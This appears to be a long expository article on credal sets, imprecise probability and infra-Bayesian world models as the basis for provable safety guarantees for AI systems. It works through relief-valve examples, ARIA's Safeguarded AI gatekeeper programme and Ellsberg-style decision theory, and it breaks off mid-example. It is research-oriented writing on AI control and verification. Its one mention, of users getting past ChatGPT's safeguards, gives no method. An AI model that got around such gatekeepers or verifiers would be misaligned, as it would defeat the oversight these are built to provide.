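# Credal sets, imprecise probability and infra-Bayesian world models for provable AI safety

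## What a safety verifier needs from a world model

A quantitative safety guarantee for an AI system is an upper limit on the probability of some specified harm, together with an argument, ideally a formal proof, that the system stays within that limit. Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already have to pass rigorous certification, and some researchers want the same for advanced AI. Any such proof depends on a mathematical description of the world, which may be wrong. One response is to consider a set of descriptions and certify the system against the one that makes the harm most probable.

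### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the guarantee into three parts. A world model describes how the world responds to the system's outputs. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that checks the system against the specification. If the check succeeds, the verifier produces a certificate, which is a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Anyone can inspect this proof.

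Suppose an AI controller in a chemical plant monitors the pressure in a tank and can command a relief valve to open. All the engineers know about the valve is that it fails to open on a given command with probability between 0.01 and 0.05. The specification allows a failure probability of at most 0.03.

A verifier can, at least in principle, prove from the controller's code alone that the controller sends the command whenever the pressure reading exceeds the limit. It can't prove from the code alone that the tank won't burst, because that also depends on the valve. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that a verifier without a world model can check only how outputs relate to inputs, whereas harm depends on outcomes. How much the model must cover depends on the task. For an AI system that translates code from one programming language to another, they propose a world model that contains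 little more than constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. For a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the model must include the relationship between molecular structure and disease.

In the formal version of the definition, a world model takes the current state of the world and the system's action, and returns a set of one or more probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy (the rule the system uses to choose actions). The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

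Testing can provide some of the same assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only on roads like the ones in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, which would make the estimate invalid. They also note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Relying on test results means assuming that deployment will resemble the test. A world model makes that assumption explicit, so people can dispute it.

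### How a single distribution can mislead

The simplest world model for the valve is a single number. The valve passes at 0.02 and fails at 0.04. A learner can get this number from data by Bayes' rule. It starts with a weight for each hypothesis (the prior), multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, and rescales the weights to sum to one (the posterior).

Suppose the learner has two hypotheses for the valve's failure probability, 0.01 and 0.02, both from a data sheet for valves that carry clean water. This plant's fluid is corrosive, and the real probability is 0.05. If the learner starts with equal weights and sees fifty failures in a thousand commands, its odds in favour of 0.02 will be about seventy billion to one. It will be almost certain of a failure probability that is below the tolerance but two and a half times smaller than the real one.

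Nothing went wrong in the calculation. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses on the list with one another, and 0.02 is much the better of the two. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a hypothesis $P$ predicts, on average and on a logarithmic scale, than the real process $P^*$:

$$D(P^*\,\|\,P)=\sum_x P^*(x)\,\log\frac{P^*(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Here it is about 0.016 per command for the hypothesis 0.02 and 0.041 for the hypothesis 0.01. The difference of 0.025 accumulates with every observation, so the odds in favor of 0.02 grow exponentially. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves more generally that when the real distribution lies outside the model, the posterior concentrates near the distributions in the model that are closest to it in this sense.

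Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is the process that generated the data. This definition comes from *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the field. A model is correctly specified if one of its hypotheses is that process, an assumption learning theorists call realizability. Jewson notes that the influence of a badly chosen prior fades as data come in, whereas more data generally do nothing for a misspecified model. The learner's own error bars don't protect against misspecification either, because a nominal 95 per cent interval can then contain the right value with a frequency arbitrarily far from 95 per cent, according to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020).

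A learner's confidence can even be due to chance in the sample. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a learner with two equally bad hypotheses and finds an appreciable chance that the data will lead it to assign one of them a very high probability.

An engineer who saw fifty failures where 0.02 predicts twenty would reject both hypotheses. Statistical tests of fit automate that reaction and are worth running, but *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) observes that a test can establish that a model is misspecified, never that it is not. Jewson reviews another remedy, which is to raise the likelihood to a power below one so that the data count for less. With a power of 0.1, the valve learner's odds drop from seventy billion to one to about twelve to one. They still favour 0.02, and no choice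 of power will put weight on 0.05, because it was not one of the learner's hypotheses.

A longer list of hypotheses solves the problem for the valve if failures really are independent and equally likely on each command. A learner given every failure probability from 0 to 1 will then converge on 0.05. But that condition is another realizability assumption, now about the pattern of failures rather than their rate. Failures might cluster in cold weather, or after maintenance by a particular contractor. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the real world is more complex than any model could capture, so none of a learner's hypotheses describes it. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning she was explaining, is an attempt to do without realizability. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, add that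 the assumption fails in a more basic way when the environment contains other agents as powerful as the learner, because realizability requires the learner to be more expressive than its surroundings.

### Chance, ordinary uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty

Even if the engineers knew that the valve fails on exactly 2 per cent of commands, they could not predict whether it would fail on the next one. This uncertainty is due to chance, and a single probability describes it completely.

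Now suppose the manufacturer has two production lines. Three quarters of its valves come from a line with failure probability 0.01, and the rest come from a line with failure probability 0.05. The engineers do not know which line made theirs. This is ordinary uncertainty over hypotheses, and because the hypotheses have known weights, the engineers can use a single failure probability, the weighted average $0.75\times0.01+0.25\times0.05=0.02$.

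In the original case the engineers have only the two bounds. They could invent weights, but the verdict would then depend on the weights they chose. Equal weights on the two bounds give an average of 0.03, which just meets the tolerance. Putting three quarters of the weight on the lower bound gives 0.02, a comfortable pass, and putting three quarters on the upper bound gives 0.04, a refusal. Uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, when there are no grounds for assigning a single probability. Decision theorists also call it ambiguity, in contrast with risk, where the probabilities are known. It differs from vagueness because a claim can be precise without singling out a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a coin whose bias is definitely between 2/3 and 1, and the bounds on the valve are precise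 in the same way.

### Credal sets and the worst-case rule

A credal set is a non-empty, closed, convex set of probability distributions, all of them treated as admissible. For the valve it is

$$\mathcal{C}=\{P : 0.01\le P(\text{shut})\le 0.05\}.$$

The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the name and used such sets to represent the beliefs of someone whose evidence does not warrant a definite probability. The definition requires the set to be nonempty because an empty set would make every safety claim trivially true, since it contains no model in which the claim could fail. It requires the set to be closed, meaning that the set includes its boundary, so that a worst member exists. Without the endpoint 0.05, the set would contain failure probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.05 but no largest one.

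Convexity means that if $P$ and $Q$ are in the set, so is every mixture $\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Levi held that someone torn between two distributions should leave open every weighted average of them as a possible resolution of the conflict. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* finds his argument unclear and notes the awkward consequence that mixing can destroy independence. Suppose two valves in a plant fail independently, each with probability 0.01 under one distribution and 0.05 under the other. Under an even mixture, each valve fails with probability 0.03 and both fail with probability 0.0013, whereas independence would require 0.0009. The mixtures are harmless for computing bounds, because a set and its convex hull (the set with all mixtures added) produce the same lower and upper expectations, as *Separation Properties of Sets of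 Probability Measures* (2013) states. In the valve example, the largest probability that both fail is 0.0025 with or without the mixtures.

The lower and upper expectation of a quantity $f$ are its smallest and largest expected values over the set:

$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}E_P[f],\qquad \overline{E}(f)=\max_{P\in\mathcal{C}}E_P[f].$$

When $f$ is 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, the lower and upper expectations of $f$ are the event's lower and upper probability. The valve's failure has lower probability 0.01 and upper probability 0.05, and its opening has 0.95 and 0.99. Each pair determines the other, since $\overline{P}(A)=1-\underline{P}(\text{not }A)$ for any event $A$. The statistician Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability on these notions. He interpreted the lower expectation of a gamble as the highest price one would pay for it, as *Decision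 making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) reports. A ticket that pays 1 if the valve opens is worth buying at any price up to 0.95. The complete list of such prices contains the same information as the credal set, and *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) gives the formula that recovers the set from its lower expectations.

To choose between options one needs a rule, and the worst-case rule, also known as maximin, picks the option whose lower expected value is highest. In Kosoy and Pathak's formulation, each option $x$ comes with its own credal set $\mathcal{C}(x)$ of distributions over outcomes $y$, and a reward $r(x,y)$. The best guaranteed value is

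$$\max_{x}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}(x)}E_P[r(x,y)].$$

Suppose the controller sends one command a day, and the operator values a day of running the plant at $+1$ if the valve opens and $-20$ if it stays shut, and an idle day at 0. Running the plant has expected value $1-21p$ at failure probability $p$, which is 0.79 at the favourable end of the set and $-0.05$ at the other. Since $-0.05$ is below 0, an operator following the rule leaves the plant idle. An operator who averaged the two ends would get 0.37 and run it.

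### Every member, or a few

A certificate over a credal set requires every model in the set to meet the specification. For the valve, this means $\overline{P}(\text{shut})\le0.03$. The upper probability is 0.05, so the verifier does not issue the certificate, even though every model from 0.01 to 0.03 meets the specification. This does not show that the valve is dangerous. Its real failure probability may well be 0.01, but the engineers have not excluded the models in which it is too high.

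Someone who tried a few models instead might pick 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, see three passes, and approve the valve. Adding more models of the same kind would not help, because the test would still catch a problem only if that person happened to pick a model that fails. This limitation becomes serious when the uncertain component is a person. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could give each person a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier should then have to validate the specification for every combination of those behaviours. A simulation that runs through only some plausible combinations has the same limitation as testing three valve models.

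A verifier can prove a bound on an expected value across infinitely many models with only a few calculations. An expected value changes linearly between two distributions, so it reaches its extremes at the corners of the set. *Robust Model Checking with Imprecise Markov Reward Models* (2021) relies on this for credal sets with finitely many corners, or extreme points. The valve's set has two, at 0.01 and 0.05, and evaluating both bounds the expected value for every probability in between. Unlike the earlier three evaluations, these two are a proof, because linearity extends the result to the rest of the set. For a quantity that is not linear in the probabilities, such as a variance, the worst case can lie in the interior, so checking the corners is only a test.

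### Where the model error goes

Suppose the engineers fit a better valve and put its failure probability between 0.005 and 0.025. The upper probability now meets the tolerance, so the verifier issues the certificate. If the corrosive fluid raises the true probability to 0.06, the proof is still valid even though the tank is still in danger. The engineers have assumed less than if they had picked a single value in the interval, because the interval is also correct if the true probability is any other value inside it. But the certificate now depends on the upper bound of 0.025, which somebody had to choose.

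Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such worries that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also sketch a way to discount for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably meets the specification within the model should meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This bound is about 0.37 for $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a thousand steps, and the value of $\varepsilon$ is itself a claim about the world that needs support. The remaining question is whether using a set of distributions reduces the error in a world model or moves it into the choice of the set.

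## What the guaranteed-safe AI proposals ask for

Two proposals have set out in detail how to certify AI systems against world models: a paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, and a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. In both, world models should be able to leave some things uncertain without assigning them probabilities. The paper treats a set of models as one option among several, whereas ARIA's programme provided for such uncertainty in its basic modelling language. In practice, much of the difficulty is in combining such models.

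### Over-approximation and the levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system by three criteria. The specification must encode which risks society accepts, ideally as decided by collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model. The world model must cover all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", over-approximate them conservatively.

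In formal verification, a model over-approximates a system if it allows everything the system can do and possibly more. Suppose the pressure in the chemical plant's tank is in the normal range, and the probability that it exceeds the limit within an hour is 0.001 at the bottom of that range and 0.004 at the top. A model with one state called "normal" and one probability, 0.002, does not over-approximate the tank, because it excludes the higher probabilities near the top of the range. A model that allows any probability from 0.001 to 0.004 does over-approximate it, as does a cruder model that allows any probability from 0 to 0.01. A bound that holds for every probability the cruder model allows also holds in the finer one.

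The words "if feasible" weaken this criterion considerably. The definition also allows a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, so a system checked against one distribution can qualify. The guarantee can be an estimate that converges on a correct bound only as the computation grows.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a guarantee based on a distribution over models. The method uses the posterior to search for cautious but plausible hypotheses, and derives from them a bound on the probability of harm under the unknown true hypothesis. A guardrail could reject any action whose bound is too high. The bound resembles a worst case over a set of hypotheses, except that the posterior determines the set.

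Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety they would provide if someone succeeded in building them.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to specific human-made models |
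| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A model that engineers write by hand, as they do for some aircraft controllers, would reach Level 4 or 5. Probabilistic programs written by a language model would reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

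Level 5 amounts to using the largest possible credal set. If every world is admissible, the relief valve's failure probability can be anything from 0 to 1, and the verifier can prove only that the controller sends its command.

Level 4 uses a precise notion of over-approximation. Let $f$ be the real dynamics, which gives a distribution over next states for each state. Let $a$ be a relation that links each real state to the coarser descriptions that fit it, and let $g$ be the dynamics of the coarser model. The abstraction is sound if

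$$f\,;a\;\preceq\;a\,;g,$$

where the semicolon means "followed by". Taking a real step and then describing the result must never lead outside what the coarse model allows after one describes the state first and then takes a coarse step. The condition chains a relation, which offers several descriptions without probabilities, with steps that do have probabilities. It therefore presupposes a way of combining the two.

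Even a perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough to deduce whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues would infer such facts from data, allowing for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. They also expect a single system to mix levels. A Level 5 model might be justified for its sensors, while its interactions with people would need a much weaker model.

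### People as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable, and they remark that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They therefore prefer nondeterminism, which means listing possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, though each behaviour may itself involve chance. The verifier would then check every combination of behaviours, called a behaviour profile.

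Suppose two operators share the plant's control room, and each may respond to an alarm immediately, respond late or override it. Two operators have nine possible profiles of responses. Ten would have 59,049, so a practical verifier needs proofs that each cover many profiles.

Under this scheme, someone has to list the actions operators might take, but no one has to predict which ones they will take. If the list omits overriding the alarm, the certificate does not cover an operator who overrides it. If the list includes everything an operator could physically do, it probably includes a way to burst the tank, and no controller will pass.

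### ARIA's first thesis

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan for ARIA's programme, which he then directed. Under the plan, AI systems would help build a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that lets an autonomous AI system operate only within agreed specifications and relies on proofs that a simple program can check. The plan had three technical areas. The first would develop the modelling language and the proof checker. The second would train AI systems to write world models at Levels 2 to 4 and to search for the worst case among the possibilities a model leaves open. The third would try the method on real tasks such as balancing an electricity grid.

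To the usual objections to relying on tests he adds that users can build an AI model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, which greatly widens the range of conditions an evaluation would have to cover. Dalrymple would prefer a probabilistic guarantee that holds for every member of an infinite family $I$ of plausible initial conditions:

$$P_C(\text{unsafe})\le p\quad\text{for every }C\in I.$$

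Each initial condition $C$ determines a distribution over what happens next, so the family determines a set of distributions. Adding the mixtures and the boundary turns this set into a credal set without changing the largest probability of harm. The guarantee therefore bounds an upper probability. This is stronger than bounding the average over $I$, because a rare but dangerous condition might hardly affect the average.

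Dalrymple argues against relying on probability alone because some spaces of possibilities do not come with a probability measure, or even with a natural notion of size from which to define a uniform one. He therefore asks for a framework that represents both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad".

A monad, in this context, is a rule for chaining uncertain steps. It specifies what an uncertain result is, how to treat a definite result as a special case, and how to feed an uncertain result into a next step that depends on it. For ordinary probability, an uncertain result is a distribution $p$. If the next step has distribution $q_x$ after result $x$, the chaining rule gives outcome $y$ the probability

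$$\sum_x p(x)\,q_x(y).$$

For nondeterminism, an uncertain result is a non-empty set of possibilities, and the chaining rule collects every outcome the next step allows after any of them. Such a rule lets engineers model components separately and join them later. A single monad for both nondeterminism and probability would let them do this without first having to treat all uncertainty as random or none of it.

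The thesis's reference list contains three candidates:

- *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, which belongs to the infra-Bayesian programme and its infradistributions, a generalisation of credal sets.
- *Combining nondeterminism, probability, and termination* (2021), by Matteo Mio, Ralph Sarkis and Valeria Vignudelli, which comes from theoretical computer science.
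- *Convex powerset of distributions monad* (2023), an entry by Sam Staton and Urs Schreiber in the online mathematics reference nLab.

According to Dalrymple, the first two lines of work independently arrived at much the same structure, and Kosoy's motive was AI safety alone. The structure is a closed convex set of distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than one, where the missing part is the probability that a process never returns a result. His open questions include whether the two versions can be unified and extended to systems that combine continuous change with random jumps.

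### What changed in 2026

ARIA published a second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, in May 2026 under a new programme director. It still calls for a framework that "hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty", but the corresponding passage no longer specifies a monad. It also lists the move from deterministic to probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models as one direction in which formal methods should expand.

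The rest of the plan changed more. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected in its first thesis, and ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so ARIA shifted the programme towards making society more resilient. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, where AI is making attacks more capable and formally verified software has already withstood sustained attack by testers.

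This order postpones much of the need for credal sets. A proof about a cryptographic library can treat an attacker's inputs as nondeterministic and often needs no probabilities. Epidemics and the climate are harder, and Ammann suggests that scientific modelling may require richer representations of uncertainty, and that verification there may check consistency rather than correctness. A proof of consistency would not show that an epidemic model matches the epidemic. She also observes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people rely more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and must audit these carefully. Those assumptions include the choice of credal set.

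ARIA has since moved its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" area to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". On the programme's web page, ARIA still asks its theory researchers for new ways to represent different sources of uncertainty and to "soundly over approximate" many application domains. In an earlier version of the page, ARIA described the intended output as a single dissertation-length artefact and expected these representations to provide the models for later verification.

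### Why coin tosses and unknowns do not combine freely

Suppose we know nothing about whether a valve will open. A plain nondeterministic model has two possibilities, "certainly opens" and "certainly stays shut". Tossing a fair coin and ignoring the result should make no difference. But if the model allows the unknown to turn out one way after heads and the other way after tails, it gains a third possibility, that the valve opens with probability one half.

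Convex sets remove this problem. The convex hull of the two certainties contains every probability of opening from 0 to 1, so the third possibility was already there. The convex powerset construction builds on this idea by representing an uncertain result as a convex set of distributions. If the first step has the set $S$ and the next step has the set $F_i$ after result $i$, the combined set is

$$\operatorname{conv}\Big\{\sum_i p_i\,q_i \;:\; p\in S,\ q_i\in F_i\Big\},$$

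where conv stands for the convex hull. The formula allows a separate choice of $q_i$ after each result $i$. That freedom is harmless when the unknowns behind the different $F_i$ are unrelated, but it causes trouble when they are the same unknown.

### Two valves and one fluid

Suppose the tank has two relief valves, A and B, made of different alloys. On each command, a selector randomly picks A or B with probability 0.5 each. The fluid in the tank is either acidic or alkaline, and the engineers have no grounds for assigning a probability to either. Valve A fails with probability 0.05 in acid and 0.01 in alkali. Valve B fails with probability 0.01 in acid and 0.05 in alkali.

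If the fluid is acidic, the probability that the chosen valve fails is $\tfrac12\times0.05+\tfrac12\times0.01=0.03$. If it is alkaline, the two terms swap and the sum is the same, so the system meets the tolerance of 0.03 in both cases.

Now suppose separate teams model the valves. Each team correctly reports a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.05. When the verifier combines the two reports with the selector, the convex powerset construction gives a range from 0.01 to 0.05, and the verifier refuses the certificate. The worst case in that range requires acid in the tank whenever the selector picks A and alkali whenever it picks B, which is impossible because the selector has no effect on the fluid.

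The loss can be larger when both valves receive every command and the tank bursts only if both stay shut. If the valves fail independently given the fluid, the probability of a burst is $0.05\times0.01=0.0005$ for either fluid. The separate reports allow a probability of 0.0025, which is five times as high.

The order of description matters too, because the convex powerset monad is not commutative. The construction gives exactly 0.03 if the model settles the fluid before running the selector, but a range of 0.01 to 0.05 if the selector runs first. The same plant therefore passes or fails depending on which of two unrelated steps the engineer wrote down first.

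Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, show that this problem extends beyond one particular construction. They start from rules that most programmers would take for granted. Unrelated steps can swap places, a step can be dropped if its result is never used, and a step that occurs in both branches of an if-then-else can move in front of it. Applying these rules one at a time, they transform a program that uses one unknown into a program that uses two.

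In the plant, the argument begins with the fluid settled before the selector runs. We can swap these steps and then move the question about the fluid into each branch, so that it appears once for valve A and once for valve B. Nothing in the program's text now indicates that the two questions have the same answer, so moving both back to the front produces a model with two independent fluids. Each step looks harmless, but together they raise the bound from 0.03 to 0.05.

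Liell-Cock and Staton also point to an algebraic obstacle. Write $a\oplus b$ for an unknown choice between $a$ and $b$, and $a+b$ for a choice by fair coin. If the order of the two kinds of choice does not matter, then

$$(a\oplus b)+(b\oplus a)=(a+b)\oplus(b+a).$$

An unknown choice between $a$ and $b$ ought to be the same as one between $b$ and $a$. The left side is then a coin toss between two identical things, so it equals $a\oplus b$. By the same reasoning, the right side equals $a+b$. An unknown choice is therefore equivalent to a fair coin toss, which removes the distinction between Knightian uncertainty and chance.

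### Giving the unknowns names

Participants in ARIA's first workshop, in December 2023, had raised the lack of commutativity as a problem and asked whether variable names could solve it. Liell-Cock and Staton propose a solution of this kind, in which every unknown gets a name and two uses of the same name always take the same value. A model is then a table with one row for each combination of values the named unknowns can take, and each row contains an ordinary probability distribution. If the two valves use different names for the fluid, the table has four rows.

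| Fluid at valve A | Fluid at valve B | Probability that the chosen valve fails |
|---|---|---|
| acid | acid | 0.03 |
| acid | alkali | 0.05 |
| alkali | acid | 0.01 |
| alkali | alkali | 0.03 |

If they use one name, only the first and last rows exist. Taking all mixtures of the rows gives a credal set, with a range of 0.01 to 0.05 for two names and the single value 0.03 for one.

Each model also carries a label, its grade, that records which unknowns it depends on. The resulting structure is called a graded monad. Joining two models keeps their unknowns distinct unless the modeller declares them to be the same, so two teams that happen to use the same name for an unknown do not link their models by accident. The usual rules for rearranging programs then hold, with adjustments to the grades.

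The first of Liell-Cock and Staton's two theorems about the method compares it with the convex powerset construction. Joining models with their names intact and then extracting the credal set always gives a subset of the result of extracting the credal sets first and then joining them, so the bounds can only stay the same or become tighter. In the paper's example, which has three possible outcomes, the named version excludes some distributions but leaves the lower and upper probability of every event unchanged. It tightens only the bounds on other expected values, such as the difference between two outcomes' probabilities.

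By the second theorem, no coarser notion of equality between models preserves both the rules and the connection with credal sets. For example, valves A and B have the same credal set in isolation, but a selector that chooses between A and B has a failure probability of exactly 0.03, while a selector that chooses between two copies of A can have any failure probability from 0.01 to 0.05. A model that records only each valve's credal set cannot distinguish the two plants.

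*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (July 2026) implements named unknowns in a programming language. When a model calls the same component more than once, the modeller can use an operation that tags every name in the component. In one example, unknowns affect a robot's chances of moving forwards or backwards. The score is worst when the robot is as likely as possible to move forwards on its first move and as likely as possible to stay put on its second. This case requires separate unknowns for the two moves. If one persistent unknown, such as a slope in the floor, governed both, a modeller could rule this case out by using the same name twice.

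Liell-Cock and Staton work with finite sets of outcomes and a small language without recursion. In its theses, ARIA asks for much more, including continuous quantities such as pressure. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) covers a broad class of spaces that includes the real line. It uses domain theory, which orders descriptions by how much information they contain and obtains exact objects as limits of partial ones.

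Edalat and colleagues give a common foundation for uncertainty about the event and uncertainty about the distribution. As an example of the first, suppose a pressure gauge of limited precision gives a reading that is clearly above the limit with probability 0.02 and too close to call with probability 0.01. The probability that the pressure exceeds the limit is then between 0.02 and 0.03, even though the distribution of readings is exactly known. If that distribution is known only to lie in a credal set, the range can widen further. However, a more precise description of the gauge would not show whether two valves share a fluid.

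### Deciding what the parts share

A related problem arose earlier in research on credal networks. A credal network is a diagram of variables and their dependencies, with a credal set for each variable given the values of the variables that influence it. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) assumes that modellers specify these sets separately, partly because sets that constrain one another complicate conditional independence. Under that assumption, the two valve reports alone give the wide range. The engineers can still get 0.03 if they add the fluid to the diagram as a separate variable, which serves the same purpose as a shared name. They would allow any probability that the fluid is acid and make both valves depend on it.

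Even then, the network does not determine a unique joint set. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* notes that credal sets have several concepts of independence and that the local sets can be combined into a joint set in several ways. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) considers strong independence, which requires the corners of the joint set to factorise as independent probabilities do. This is reasonable when one regards the set as containing a single correct model. A safety verifier takes that view, so strong independence is a natural choice here, but the engineers still have to justify assuming independence at all.

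For a safety certificate, treating one fluid as two is a safer mistake than treating two as one. It enlarges the credal set, which remains a conservative over-approximation, so the verifier refuses a certificate for a plant that meets the tolerance. Rectangularity, the assumption in robust Markov decision processes that the worst case can vary from state to state, involves a similar trade-off. Treating two fluids as one shrinks the set. If valve B is on a separate line that carries alkali while valve A is exposed to acid, the real failure probability is 0.05, but the model with a single name gives 0.03 and the verifier issues the certificate.

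## Choosing between a single prior and a set

Engineers who have worked out what their unknowns have in common still have to justify not assigning them probabilities, because a critic can tell them to pick a prior, even a rough one, and calculate as usual. Economists and philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly in terms of bets. Only some of their arguments apply to safety proofs.

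### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known case in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a bettor chooses between tickets that pay $100.

| Ticket pays on | Probability of winning | Worst-case expected value |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
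| black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33.33 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |

Many people prefer red to black, and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution produces both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black, but the second pair of tickets only adds yellow to each side, so the second preference requires black to be more probable than red. The worst-case rule produces both if the credal set fixes red at 1/3 and lets black range from 0 to 2/3.

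A defender of single priors can call this pattern a common mistake. Howard Raiffa's reply, from the same year, adapts easily to this urn. A bettor who can choose the colour can toss a coin to decide between black and yellow. This wins with probability exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so there is no reason to pay extra for red. But the reply doesn't help a bettor who already holds a ticket on black, or engineers who cannot choose the fluid in their tank.

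### Buying and selling prices

In Walley's theory, the lower expectation of a gamble is the highest price a bettor would pay for it, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which the bettor would sell it. For the ticket on red, both prices are $33.33. For the ticket on black, they are $0 and $66.67, and the bettor neither buys nor sells at prices in between.

On the strict Bayesian view, every gamble has one fair price, at which a rational person would take either side. Walley saw no reason for someone with little evidence to be that willing to trade, so he set two weaker requirements. First, a person's buying prices must not guarantee a loss. Someone who would pay $40 for each of three tickets, on red, black and yellow, would spend $120 to receive $100. Second, the prices must be coherent with one another. Someone who would pay $20 for black and $20 for yellow, but only $30 for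 "black or yellow", has overlooked that the two separate tickets together have the same payoff as the combined one.

Walley proved that buying prices are coherent in this sense exactly when they are the lower expectations of some credal set. A bettor can therefore set a buying price below their selling price without being exposed to a sure loss. But the theory often doesn't determine whether to trade, because neither trading nor refusing is preferred at a price between the two.

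### The axioms behind the worst-case rule

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler closed that gap in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). They considered a person who can rank any two options, where an option assigns a lottery with known odds to each possible state of the world. They asked which conditions on the ranking make it agree with the worst-case rule.

Most of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms also belong to the standard theory of expected utility. The ranking of options is complete and transitive, it has no sudden jumps, an option that is at least as good as another in every state ranks at least as high, and some options rank above others. The standard theory also requires independence: if someone prefers $f$ to $g$, they must prefer a coin toss between $f$ and any third option $h$ to a coin toss between $g$ and $h$. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when $h$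 has the same value in every state, a condition they called certainty independence.

Ellsberg's urn shows why the weaker version is necessary. Let $h$ be a ticket on yellow. A coin toss between tickets on red and yellow has a worst-case value of $16.67, which occurs when the urn contains no yellow balls. A coin toss between tickets on black and yellow is worth $33.33 whatever the urn contains. Mixing with yellow therefore reverses the preference for red over black, because the combined number of black and yellow balls is known even though the number of each is not. If $h$ is instead a certain $20, the mixture with red has a worst-case value of $26.67 and the mixture with black has one of $10, so red is still preferred.

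Their remaining axiom is uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a coin toss between them is at least as good as either. Black and yellow tickets are each worth $0 in the worst case, while a coin toss between them is worth $33.33. From these axioms Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that there is a credal set $\mathcal{C}$ and a utility function $u$ such that

$$f\succeq g\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}E_P[u(f)]\;\ge\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}E_P[u(g)],$$

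where $f\succeq g$ means that the person likes $f$ at least as much as $g$. The set is unique, and it shrinks to a single distribution if the person satisfies independence in full.

The theorem reconstructs the set from a person's choices, so it doesn't guarantee that the set contains the real distribution. Someone who was sure that the urn held between 10 and 20 black balls could satisfy every axiom even if it held 50.

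### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that a rational person has a single probability for each claim. His example uses two bets on a hypothesis $H$. Bet A loses $10 if $H$ is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if $H$ is true and loses $10 otherwise. A bookmaker offers them one after the other to a bettor who knows in advance that both are coming. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is foolish.

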